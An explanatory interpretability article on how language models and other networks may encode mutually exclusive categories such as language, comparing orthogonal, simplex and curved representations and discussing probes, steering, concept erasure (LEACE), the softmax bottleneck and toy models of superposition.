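# How neural networks encode mutually exclusive categories, and what linear methods miss

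## Categorical variables and the shapes they might take

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes, at each point, how likely every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is. Predicting well depends on facts about the text that can't be read from any single token, such as what language it is in. After half a page of French, the next word is almost certainly French too, so the network has to carry information about the language forward from earlier words. Language is a categorical variable, meaning that it takes exactly one of K values at a time. If the possible languages are English, French, German and Russian, then K = 4. The persona a model is playing and the kind of user it is talking to are also categorical variables, though they are harder to define.

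Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, want to know what form a categorical variable takes in the numbers a network computes. Many of their tools rely on straight lines and flat planes. Whether those tools suit a categorical variable depends on how the network arranges its values. The network might give each value its own direction, at right angles to the others, or it might place the values at the corners of a simplex (a triangle for three values, a tetrahedron for four) or at points on a curved surface.

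### Activations, probes and steering

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer maintains a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. An activation is the vector the network computes for one token at one layer. It typically contains several thousand numbers and can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a vector whose length and starting point are ignored. Because every layer adds to the stream, activations tend to grow longer with depth, which is partly why *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) compares them by angle instead of distance.

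One can locate a network's representation of French by running many French texts through the network and averaging the activations at a chosen layer. This average is the class mean for French. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) averages the activations for each of a set of ordered values in the same way, then applies principal component analysis to the averages to find the directions along which they vary most.

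A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation h by a weighted sum plus a constant, w·h + b. One score and one threshold are enough to distinguish two languages. For four languages, there are two common designs. A one-versus-rest probe uses a single threshold to separate one language from all the others, so covering all four takes four probes. A multinomial probe computes one score per language and predicts the language with the highest score.

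Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. The simplest method adds the difference of means, the vector from the English class mean to the French one, to the activations of an English text. If the model then continues in French, adding the vector has changed the output language, which a successful probe alone would not guarantee.

A probe and a steering vector for the same feature can point in different directions, although both are lists of numbers of the same length. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a small example with two features, "cat" and "happy". The vectors that write these features into the activation overlap, but each probe is at right angles to the vector that writes the other feature. Each probe therefore recovers its own feature perfectly, even though it doesn't point along the vector that writes that feature.

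### One concept, one direction

Most of these tools are based on the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its current popularity to a 2022 formulation by Nelson Elhage and colleagues: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." The survey found five papers using the term by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. In its narrow form, the hypothesis is that each concept has one direction, and that the concept's strength is how far an activation extends along that direction.

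On this view, an activation is a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature of the input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives "is written in French" as an example of a feature. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. In the strong version of the hypothesis, all features have such directions, but Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples. In the weak version, some features do, which is hard to refute because any feature that fails the test can be called an exception.

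Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three meanings of "linear" in use, which they illustrate with English and French. In the subspace sense, the differences between matched pairs such as "king" and "roi" all lie along one line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe recovers the probability that the output is French. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes English output to French without changing anything else. They proved that a suitable way of measuring angles unifies the three meanings, but their proof covers only two-valued concepts.

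Any two points lie on a line, so a single vector captures the whole difference between the English and French class means. Adding or subtracting it moves between the two. Four languages on one line would have an order, and steering from the first to the third would pass through the second. An order might suit weekdays or sizes, but nothing about English, French, German and Russian suggests one. For every pair to be equally far apart, K points need at least K − 1 dimensions, so three points need a plane and four need three dimensions.

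One could instead keep a separate direction for every pair of languages. Four languages make six pairs, but only three of those directions are independent, because going from English to French and then from French to Russian must end at the same place as going from English to Russian. If the four means are equally spaced, the English-to-French and English-to-Russian vectors meet at 60 degrees rather than at right angles. Park and colleagues want right angles only between concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and whether it refers to a man or a woman. They note that English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not meet this condition, since a text cannot change from English to both French and Russian at once.

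The other option is to drop the contrasts and give each language its own yes-or-no feature. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier theory in this way in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They assign a vector to a feature with no natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal, and represent a categorical concept as a polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners are the vectors of the concept's values.

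### Three candidate shapes

Suppose first that each language has its own direction, at right angles to the other three. A French text has a positive component along the French direction and zero along the others. The four class means then span four dimensions, and the origin, where all four components are zero, can represent "no language".

In a simplex, the class means are the corners, and no corner is a weighted average of the others, even if negative weights are allowed. Four corners make a tetrahedron, which is regular if all its edges are equal. The tetrahedron is the convex hull of the four means, the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one. The four weights that give a point are its barycentric coordinates. A point with weights 0.75 on French and 0.25 on English lies a quarter of the way along the edge from French to English.

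The third candidate is a manifold, a surface in activation space that may be curved. The class means and any intermediate values the network can represent lie on this surface, but a straight line between two means may leave it. The standard example is the days of the week arranged in a circle.

The simplex is the best-supported shape, though the evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 classifiers on seven datasets, using three families of architecture, and kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. In the last layer before the output, the activations of each class shrank towards their mean. The class means, measured from the average of all activations, approached equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(C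 − 1) between each pair for C classes. This is the widest equal angle that C vectors can have. But those networks were trained with explicit labels for every class and equal numbers of examples in each, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) ties the result to training whose main goal is this kind of balanced separation. Language models aren't trained on explicit labels such as "French", so the simplex is only a reasonable guess for them.

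### Why the first two shapes are nearly one

The cosine that Papyan and colleagues measured also appears if one starts from right angles. Take K orthogonal vectors of length one, e₁ to e_K, and let m be their mean. Subtract m from each. The product of two different centred vectors is

(eᵢ − m)·(eⱼ − m) = 0 − 1/K − 1/K + 1/K = −1/K,

and the squared length of each is 1 − 1/K. Dividing the first by the second gives the cosine:

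cos = −1/(K − 1).

For K = 4 the cosine is −1/3, which gives an angle of about 109 degrees, the same as between lines drawn from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to any two of its corners. Only the origin has moved, so every pair of points is still √2 apart.

When K = 2, the cosine is −1, so the two centred vectors point in opposite directions along one line. The one-direction picture is therefore the smallest simplex. When K = 100, the cosine is about −0.01, so an ordinary measurement of angles would hardly distinguish a simplex from a set of orthogonal directions, even without centring.

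Whether the class means are orthogonal or form a simplex can depend on whether the classifier has a bias term, a constant added to each class score. Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, analysed a simplified network in which the last-layer activations can take any values, trained with squared error and a penalty on large weights and activations. In the best solution, the class means are orthogonal if the classifier has no bias term and form a regular simplex centred on the origin if it has an unpenalised one. Subtracting the overall mean from the orthogonal class means produces such a simplex.

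Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) also obtained orthogonal class means, but in a different way, in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*. Their two-layer network replaces negative activations with zero, so the cosine between two class means can't be negative. They proved that the means end up at right angles if the classes are already well separated in the data. Here too, removing the mean direction leaves a simplex.

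The conversion also works in reverse. Adding the same vector of length 1/2, perpendicular to the centred tetrahedron from the example, to all four corners makes them orthogonal. The orthogonal and simplex descriptions therefore differ by one shared component, and whether it belongs to the variable is an empirical question. If the component fades when the input is a column of digits in no language, it carries information about language, and the orthogonal description is better. If it is equally strong on every input, it is a constant offset, and the simplex describes everything that varies.

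How to measure angles is a further choice. A language model's final step scores each possible next token by taking the product of a context vector and that token's own vector. Park and colleagues (2024) point out that stretching and shearing all the token vectors with any invertible matrix, and applying the compensating matrix to the context vectors, leaves every score unchanged. Training depends only on the resulting probabilities, so it cannot determine the angles.

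Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by which linear changes of coordinates preserve them. Any invertible linear map preserves the number of dimensions that a set of centred points spans, but only rotation and uniform scaling preserve cosines and right angles. They add that the allowed changes differ between parts of a network, so an argument that angles are meaningless at the output step does not automatically apply to the middle layers.

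Any four means that do not lie in a common plane become a regular tetrahedron under some invertible map, so the finding that they span three dimensions is more robust than the finding that they form a regular simplex. Near-right angles are weak evidence for the same reason, and also because even random vectors are nearly orthogonal in a space of thousands of dimensions, as Lee and colleagues note about earlier claims of this sort.

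### Multidimensional, curved and readable

Much of the argument over whether representations are "linear" conflates three independent properties. A variable is multidimensional if its class means span more than one dimension after centring, curved if the values between those means lie on a surface that bends, and linearly readable if a linear probe recovers its value from the activation.

Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at the AI company Anthropic, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the 2022 formulation had mixed up two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Linearity here means that features combine by addition and that a feature's representation scales up as the feature gets stronger. Olah considered linearity the deeper property, and a feature with several dimensions can have it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025),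 in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, accept the distinction. The circles they found for weekdays and months are linear in that each lies in a flat subspace of few dimensions, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. Lee and colleagues nonetheless list the same circles as counterexamples, so a reader has to check which meaning of "linear" an author is using.

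A simplex of languages and a circle of weekdays are both multidimensional and linearly readable, but the simplex is flat and the circle is curved. The circle is linearly readable because a straight cut can separate any one weekday from the other six, so high probe accuracy is no evidence against curvature. A flat arrangement can also fail to be linearly readable. If three values lie in a row on a line, no single threshold separates the middle one from its neighbours.

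Engels and colleagues also require that a truly multidimensional feature not break down into simpler parts. One kind of breakdown is a mixture, in which some of the inputs occupy fewer dimensions than the whole. Their example is "breed of dog", with one corner of a simplex per breed. The four languages fail the requirement in the same way, because three of their corners lie in a plane and the fourth lies outside it. A search for irreducible features in this sense would tend to pass over a language simplex by design, so finding circles but no simplices would be little evidence of how common simplices are.

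Being able to read a variable from a network's activations also doesn't show that the network uses it. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes this point about variables with many values, where a probe may separate all the classes even though no consistent vector turns one value into another. Lee and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data behind any claim, and to state whether the information is only known to be present or is also used by the network.

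### What would tell the shapes apart

A natural first step is to measure how many dimensions the class means span after centring. The means for the seven weekdays would span two dimensions if they lay on a flat circle, and six if they were the corners of a simplex. Spanning K − 1 dimensions, the maximum for K classes, does not rule out curvature, because a curved surface can pass through the corners of any simplex. Olah suspected that networks may fold a curved feature into extra dimensions to keep neighbouring values distinguishable, in which case what looks like noise around a circle could be part of the structure. Class means also hide the spread of individual activations, and *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* warns that the means can line up along one dimension while the activations are scattered or fall into several clumps.

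So the evidence on curvature has to come from points between the means. Olah gives the example of midnight on Tuesday. If a network places it between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous feature. For languages, one could use sentences that switch language halfway, or an opening word such as "restaurant" that English, French and German share. If the network represents its uncertainty as a weighted average of the means, those activations should fall inside the flat simplex, at barycentric coordinates close to each language's probability given the text. On a curved manifold, they would bulge away from the simplex. If no input produces an intermediate activation, the variable amounts to K separate clusters, and the question of whether it is curved has no clear answer.

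Steering can produce activations that natural text does not. For example, researchers can set the activation halfway between the English and French means and let the model continue. If the languages form a flat simplex, the output should mix English and French, with no more Russian than before. If they lie on a curved manifold, the halfway point is off the surface, and the output might degrade or switch to a third language. Shrinking the French component to zero without adding another language would give evidence about the shared component. If the network uses orthogonal directions with a meaningful origin, the result should look like text in no language. Moving to the centre of the simplex should instead make all four languages about equally likely. Any large enough edit can disrupt a model, so breakdown alone would be weak evidence, and both experiments need a comparison with edits of the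 same size in random directions.

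## What a linear readout can and cannot recover

Put three classes at −1, 0 and +1 on a line. A one-versus-rest probe cannot isolate the middle class, because any half-line that contains 0 also contains −1 or +1. A multinomial probe can, for example with the scores −x, 0.5 and x:

| Activation x | Left: −x | Middle: 0.5 | Right: x | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | left |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | middle |
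| +1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | right |

The middle class has the highest score whenever x is between −0.5 and +0.5, but only because of its constant term. Without constant terms, every score is a multiple of x, so all three classes tie at x = 0.

### One threshold or several scores

The two designs differ in the same way in any number of dimensions. If one class mean is a weighted average of the others, the value of a linear readout at that mean is the same weighted average of its values at the others, so it can't exceed all of them. A one-versus-rest threshold can therefore isolate a class mean only if that mean lies outside the convex hull of the others. If it does, a hyperplane always separates it from the hull.

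A linear readout with a threshold can isolate each of the four corners of a language tetrahedron. Whether it can also isolate a fifth state, "no language", depends on where the network represents it. If the languages have orthogonal directions of length one and "no language" is at the origin, the four components sum to 0 for "no language" and to 1 for every language, so a threshold of 0.5 on the sum isolates it. If "no language" is at the centre of the tetrahedron, it is the average of the four corners, so no threshold on a linear readout can separate it from all of them.

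A multinomial probe with constants can separate any K distinct points. To see why, write out the squared distance from an activation x to the class mean μₖ:

‖x − μₖ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2μₖ·x + ‖μₖ‖².

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest mean is the one with the highest value of μₖ·x − ½‖μₖ‖², which is a weighted sum plus a constant. Each mean is nearest to itself, so at each mean, that mean's class has the highest score. For the means −1, 0 and +1, the scores are −x − ½, 0 and x − ½, which are the scores in the table minus ½.

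The activations for a real class form a cloud rather than a single point, and clouds are harder to separate. The region where one class scores highest is convex, with flat sides, so even a multinomial probe makes errors when one cloud wraps around another.

Identifying a class is also easier than recovering how strongly a feature is present. Shi and colleagues discuss two sparse features, each usually zero, that can be stored in a single dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. Then max(0, h) returns f₁ and max(0, −h) returns f₂, with errors only when both features are active, but the best linear estimate of either feature explains only half of its variance. If the two features exclude each other, as the values of a categorical variable do, the nonlinear readout is always correct, and the possible states form the same row of three, with "neither feature" in the middle.

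When there are many features, the number of dimensions a linear readout needs depends mostly on how many features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that this requirement grows almost with the square of the number of active features, whereas for nonlinear readouts it can grow nearly in proportion to that number. The gap remains even if each yes-or-no feature has its own threshold. The requirement depends on the total number of features only through its logarithm. A language variable with 100 values therefore needs few extra dimensions, since it adds 100 features but only one of them is active at a time.

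### Tokens that can never win

The output layer of a language model is a multinomial probe with one class per token, often without bias terms. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) gives the usual form, in which a token's probability is proportional to exp(h·w), where h is the context vector and w is the token's unembedding vector. If w lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, the token's score is always a weighted average of their scores, so it can never score higher than all of them.

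If three tokens have vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and a fourth has (0, 0), then a context vector (h₁, h₂) gives them scores of h₁, h₂, −h₁ − h₂ and 0. The first three scores sum to zero, so at least one of them is always zero or more, and the fourth token can tie but never win. A token can win only if its vector is a corner of the hull. Even a token on the surface, halfway along an edge, can at best tie with the two ends.

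Giving the fourth token a constant of 0.5 lets it score highest inside a small triangle around the origin, where the other three scores are all below 0.5. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) point out in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* that constants create closed regions like this one, so the length of the context vector matters as well as its direction. Even when a region exists, the network may never produce activations inside it.

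Grivas and colleagues searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for unreachable tokens. They found some in 13 of the translation models, all from one family, and none in the language models, which included BERT and GPT-2. Most of the affected tokens were rare fragments with little effect on translation. These models are old, but the scarcity of unreachable tokens is consistent with the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In such a space, random points are likely all to be corners of their convex hull, even when they far outnumber the dimensions. With random weights and 10,000 classes, the researchers expected no unreachable classes beyond about 30 dimensions.

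Godey and Artzi (2026) proved in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a two-dimensional output layer can, in principle, identify the most likely token and match its probability to any precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. For example, if the token vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, each token scores highest when the context vector points in its direction. But with 50,000 tokens on a circle of radius one, the context vector would need a length of more than 100 million for a token's score to exceed its neighbour's by 1.

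A small output layer restricts the full ranking of tokens much more than it restricts which token can rank first. With four tokens in two dimensions, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven random token vectors in three dimensions allow 352 of 5,040 rankings. A small output layer also restricts exact probabilities, which was the original point of the "softmax bottleneck". If the true log-probabilities vary in too many independent ways across contexts, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context. The practical effect may be small. *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens.

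Training may fail to find a linear readout even when one exists. Godey and Artzi trained a transformer with 576 dimensions on an artificial language in which each text is one symbol repeated, so the model only has to learn a categorical variable, the identity of the symbol. It succeeded with small vocabularies, but with 131,072 symbols it failed at every learning rate they tried, although each symbol appeared about 300 times on average. They attribute the failure to the error signal, which has one number per token and must pass back through far fewer dimensions. In several families of pretrained models, the signal lost 95 to 99% of its size on the way.

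### Classes with equal means

Some linear score can always distinguish two different class means, but when the means coincide, every linear score has the same average on both classes. One example is the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The value 0 occurs at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the value 1 occurs at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so if all four combinations are equally common, both class means are (½, ½). A disc inside a ring with the same centre is a continuous example.

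A single nonlinear unit is enough to make the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂ linearly readable. Let r = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three points. Then x₁ + x₂ − 2r equals the exclusive-or. A linear probe may therefore fail to recover a variable at one layer but recover it perfectly at the next.

*LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, proved that no linear probe beats the best constant guess on any convex loss if and only if all class means are the same. Convex losses include cross-entropy and squared error, the usual choices for training a probe.

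One half of the proof uses averaging. A linear probe's average score within a class equals its score at the class mean, and if the loss is convex, the average loss within the class is at least the loss at that average score. The probe therefore does no better than it would if every activation were replaced by its class mean. If the class means coincide, this replacement puts every activation at the same point, so the probe can do no better than a constant guess.

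For the other half, start from the best constant guess under cross-entropy, which gives each class k its true frequency pₖ. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights for class k is

pₖ(μ − μₖ),

where μ is the overall mean. If any class mean differs from μ, this slope is not zero, and a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

The theorem also explains why the middle class on a line is hard for a one-versus-rest probe. If the three classes are equally common, the left and right classes together have a mean of 0, the same as the middle class. The variable "middle or not" therefore has equal class means, even though the three-way variable does not. A one-versus-rest probe trained with cross-entropy would do no better than a constant prediction, while a multinomial probe on the same activations would make no errors.

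Accuracy is not a convex loss, so some thresholds can beat chance even when the class means are equal. On the exclusive-or, the rule "predict 0 if x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5, otherwise predict 1" is right on three of the four points. *LEACE* implies only that ordinary training gives no reason to prefer that rule. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of another. Suppose one class always scores 0, and the other scores −1 two thirds of the time and +2 otherwise. Both classes average 0, but the first outranks the second in two thirds of comparisons.

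### Erasing a variable

Linear probes cannot recover a variable if and only if its classes have equal mean activations, so one can hide the variable from them by making those means equal. Belrose and colleagues derived the edit that does this with the smallest average squared change to the activations, and named it LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). It subtracts the overall mean, whitens the activations, removes the directions in which the class means then differ, and undoes the whitening.

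The whitening in LEACE preserves information that plain deletion would destroy. Suppose the English and French means differ only in the first coordinate, and that this coordinate is correlated with the second. Setting the first coordinate to its average would equalise the means. LEACE instead replaces it with a value predicted from the second coordinate. This also equalises the means, because the second coordinate has the same mean in both languages, and it changes the activation less.

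Erasing a variable with K values takes at most K − 1 dimensions. The K differences μₖ − μ between the class means and the overall mean sum to zero when weighted by class frequency, so at most K − 1 of them are independent. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT by removing 17 dimensions. An older method repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the directions it uses. After this method had removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, a new probe could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common tag.

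They then erased the tags at every layer of larger models, from first to last. The loss of LLaMA 7B, a model from Meta, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model uses linearly readable information about parts of speech. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting tokens by frequency alone. The edit must have damaged more than the information about tags, so the increase is a poor measure of how much the model relies on them.

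LEACE leaves nonlinear information in place. If English activations form a tight cloud and French activations a wide one, LEACE gives both clouds the same centre, but an activation's distance from that centre still gives a good guess at its language. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a variable from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

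A variable that a linear probe cannot read across a whole dataset may still be linearly readable within a subset. The two classes of the exclusive-or have equal means over all inputs, but when the second bit is 0, the exclusive-or equals the first bit, which a linear probe reads perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over all the data from the stricter requirement of erasure within each class of the task. Similarly, a failed probe on mixed text does not rule out a variable that is readable within a single topic or format.

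### Why training for classification favours a simplex

Papyan and colleagues found in 2020 that the class means of image classifiers approach a regular simplex late in training. One can see why in a simplified network, similar to Tirer and Bruna's, that has freely chosen activations and a penalty on squared length, and is trained with cross-entropy on equally common classes.

Moving every activation to its class mean leaves the average scores unchanged, cannot raise the convex loss, and reduces the total squared length, so each class shrinks to a point. A component that all the output weights share changes every score equally and therefore has no effect on the probabilities. The penalty removes this component, which centres the arrangement on the origin.

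The remaining goal is to make each class's own score exceed the others by as much as possible for vectors of a given length. For K vectors of length one, the squared length of their sum is K plus the cosines of all K(K − 1) ordered pairs. A squared length can't be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/(K − 1). In a regular simplex, which needs at least K − 1 dimensions, every pair has exactly this cosine. If the classes are equally common, there is no reason to favour one pair over another, so the simplex is the best arrangement.

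### Soft labels and unequal classes

Next-token prediction differs from this in two ways. Some tokens are far more common than others, and several tokens can follow the same context, so the label is a probability distribution rather than a single class. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case with the same simplification, that the activations can be chosen freely.

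In their model, the scores split into two parts as training continues. One part stays finite and fits the frequencies of the tokens that follow each context. The other keeps growing and separates those tokens from the ones that never follow it. The growing part eventually dominates, and it depends only on which tokens are possible, so two contexts with the same set of possible next tokens end up pointing in the same direction even if the frequencies differ. The angles in a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens resembled the prediction after training to almost the lowest possible loss.

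Zhao and colleagues also give a shortcut for estimating the angles between contexts' activations. They represent each context by a list with 1 for every possible next token and 0 for every impossible one, then subtract the list's average from each entry. The angles between these lists approximate the angles between the activations. Suppose that K languages have n tokens each and none in common, and that any token of a language can follow any context in it. The lists for two contexts in different languages then have the dot product −n/K, and each list has the squared length n(1 − 1/K), so the cosine of the angle between them is −1/(K − 1). The languages therefore form a regular simplex, even if one supplies a hundred times as much text as another.

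Unequal vocabularies distort the simplex. For three languages with 2, 1 and 1 tokens, the shortcut gives a cosine of −0.58 between the first language and each of the others, and −0.33 between the two smaller ones. Shared tokens, such as commas, raise the cosines between languages. Three languages, each with two tokens of its own and one shared by all three, have cosines of −1/6, compared with −1/2 without the shared token.

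Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, looked for categories in the same table of possible tokens. They used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation. On sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", the strongest direction separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. "Mammal" therefore corresponded to a combination of signs along two directions rather than to a single direction. Using an exact solution for squared error, they argue that the model learns stronger directions earlier. They also argue that the same account covers ordinary classification with unequal classes.

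These results make a simplex of languages more plausible, but only near the output and under strong assumptions. The analysis requires at least as many dimensions as tokens, but language models usually have many times more tokens than dimensions. It also assumes training to the lowest possible loss. Real contexts within one language allow different next words, which would spread each corner into a cloud. The argument is much weaker for personas, because a cheerful persona and a gloomy one can use nearly the same tokens at different frequencies, so the growing part of the scores would hardly separate them.

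### Reading and writing directions

As the example of "cat" and "happy" showed, a probe doesn't have to point along the vector that writes its feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the two directions can be almost orthogonal. If feature i has writing vector aᵢ, its reading vector bᵢ only has to satisfy bᵢ·aᵢ ≈ 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ ≈ 0 for every other feature j.

The construction starts with orthogonal vectors of length one: c₁ to c_m for the features, and two more, p and q. Set

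aᵢ = cᵢ + λp and bᵢ = cᵢ + λq.

Every reading is exact, because p and q are orthogonal to each other and to all the cᵢ. The cosine between a feature's reading and writing vectors is 1/(1 + λ²), and the cosine between the writing vectors of two different features is λ²/(1 + λ²). For λ = 3 these are 0.1 and 0.9, which correspond to angles of about 84 and 26 degrees. The full proof uses nearly orthogonal vectors, which allow more features than dimensions but introduce small errors.

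Limiting the lengths of a feature's reading and writing vectors keeps them from being nearly orthogonal. If bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, the cosine between the two vectors is 1 divided by the product of their lengths, so a small cosine needs long vectors. If no vector is longer than γ and every reading error is below ε, the cosine is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With γ = 1 and errors close to zero, the reading and writing directions must nearly coincide, and different features must be nearly orthogonal. Long reading vectors amplify noise in the activations, so there is some pressure against them in training. But the theorem only establishes what is possible, so the lengths in trained models have to be measured.

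The construction is less of a problem for a categorical variable. Exactly one value is active at a time, so every activation contains λp, and subtracting one class mean from another cancels it. The differences a₁ − a₂ and b₁ − b₂ both equal c₁ − c₂. The vector from the English mean to the French mean would therefore match the difference between the two probe vectors exactly, even though the two vectors in each language's pair are 84 degrees apart.

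Subtraction does not help when another variable changes the activations along nearly the same direction as language. Suppose that the difference between the French and English means is (1, 0.1), and that the topic of the text varies strongly along (1, 0). A probe unaffected by topic can use only the second coordinate. If its score is to rise by 1 from the English mean to the French mean, its vector must be (0, 10), which has a cosine of about 0.1 with the difference between the means. Adding this vector to an English activation would raise the score by 100 instead of 1, and would move the activation almost at right angles to that difference.

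## Small trained models in which the true categories are known

The theorems in the previous section show which arrangements a network could use, or would use under simplifying assumptions. To see which arrangements training produces, researchers train small networks on artificial data, where they know the true categories because they built them in.

### Sharing dimensions

Much of this work starts from a network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, designed. It compresses a list of feature values, x, into a shorter vector h and then tries to reconstruct the list:

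h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i. The biases b are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

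When only feature i is active, with value 1, the output for another feature j is ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ), which should be zero. A negative wⱼ·wᵢ causes no error because ReLU removes it, but a positive one does unless a negative bias cancels it. Errors are worse when several overlapping features are active at once, so features that rarely occur together can share dimensions with little error.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails lie opposite each other on a line perpendicular to it:

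| Feature | Direction | Output for rock and heads, before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | (½, √3/2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | (½, −√3/2, 0) | −½ | 0 |
| Scissors | (−1, 0, 0) | −½ | 0 |
| Heads | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Tails | (0, 0, −1) | −1 | 0 |

The reconstruction is exact because each game has only one outcome at a time. If rock and paper occurred together, the network would output ½ for each instead of 1.

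The triangle and the pair are the regular simplices for K = 3 and K = 2. In general, K exclusive features fit into K − 1 dimensions without error, since all the cosines in a regular simplex are negative. Opposite pairs are more compact and fit 2m exclusive features into m dimensions. With more than 2m features, some of the products wⱼ·wᵢ must be positive, and the biases have to offset them.

### Exclusive groups

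Elhage and colleagues also found that the network tended to place features that never occur together in opposite directions. It placed features that always occur together at right angles if there were enough dimensions. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) extended this to larger groups. It argues that mutual exclusion may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity (each feature being rarely active).

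The same kind of network had 12 dimensions in which to store 40 features, divided into two groups of 20. Each group had no active feature in a quarter of the samples and exactly one in the rest. After training, the reconstruction missed only 5.9% of the variance. Features from the same group overlapped, while the two groups occupied orthogonal subspaces.

Each group took up five dimensions, far fewer than the 19 that a simplex with 20 corners needs. Each group also had more than ten features, the most that five dimensions can store without error, which probably accounts for part of the missing variance.

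The experiment supports Huang and Hahn's account of which features share a subspace. Every feature was active 3.75% of the time, so sparsity cannot explain why the network separated features from different groups but let features from the same group overlap. But features don't need to be mutually exclusive for superposition to occur. The features in the pentagon were independent, and so were the 10,000 features in Guo, Liu and Gore's *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (2026). About 50 of those were active at a time, and the network always stored more features than it had dimensions.

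Sparsity isn't necessary either, since rock, paper and scissors fit into a plane even if each occurs a third of the time. Under both conditions, overlapping features rarely occur together.

Mutually exclusive features are also not always values of one categorical variable. Ivanov and colleagues point out that "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" hardly ever appear in the same text, so a network may store them in the same dimensions to save space. A shared subspace is therefore only weak evidence that its features are values of one variable.

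### Finding the groups from activations alone

In a language model, researchers don't know the features in advance. Huang and Hahn's search method, neighbour distance minimisation, uses only the activations:

1. Rotate the activation space and cut the rotated coordinates into small blocks of equal size. Each block is a candidate subspace.
2. Within each block, find the distance from every activation to its nearest neighbour.
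3. Adjust the rotation to make these distances smaller on average.
4. From time to time, estimate how much information each pair of blocks shares. Merge pairs that share too much and continue until no such pair remains.

The games example shows why short distances indicate a good division of the space. If the strength of each feature varies, the activations projected onto the rock-paper-scissors plane lie on three lines, so neighbours are close. The activations spread out when projected onto a plane that mixes the two games, so neighbours are further apart. Huang and Hahn also give a looser justification that doesn't need exclusive groups. Shorter distances mean less entropy within the blocks, and since a rotation leaves the total entropy unchanged, the blocks must depend less on each other. In the toy network, the method recovered both groups almost perfectly.

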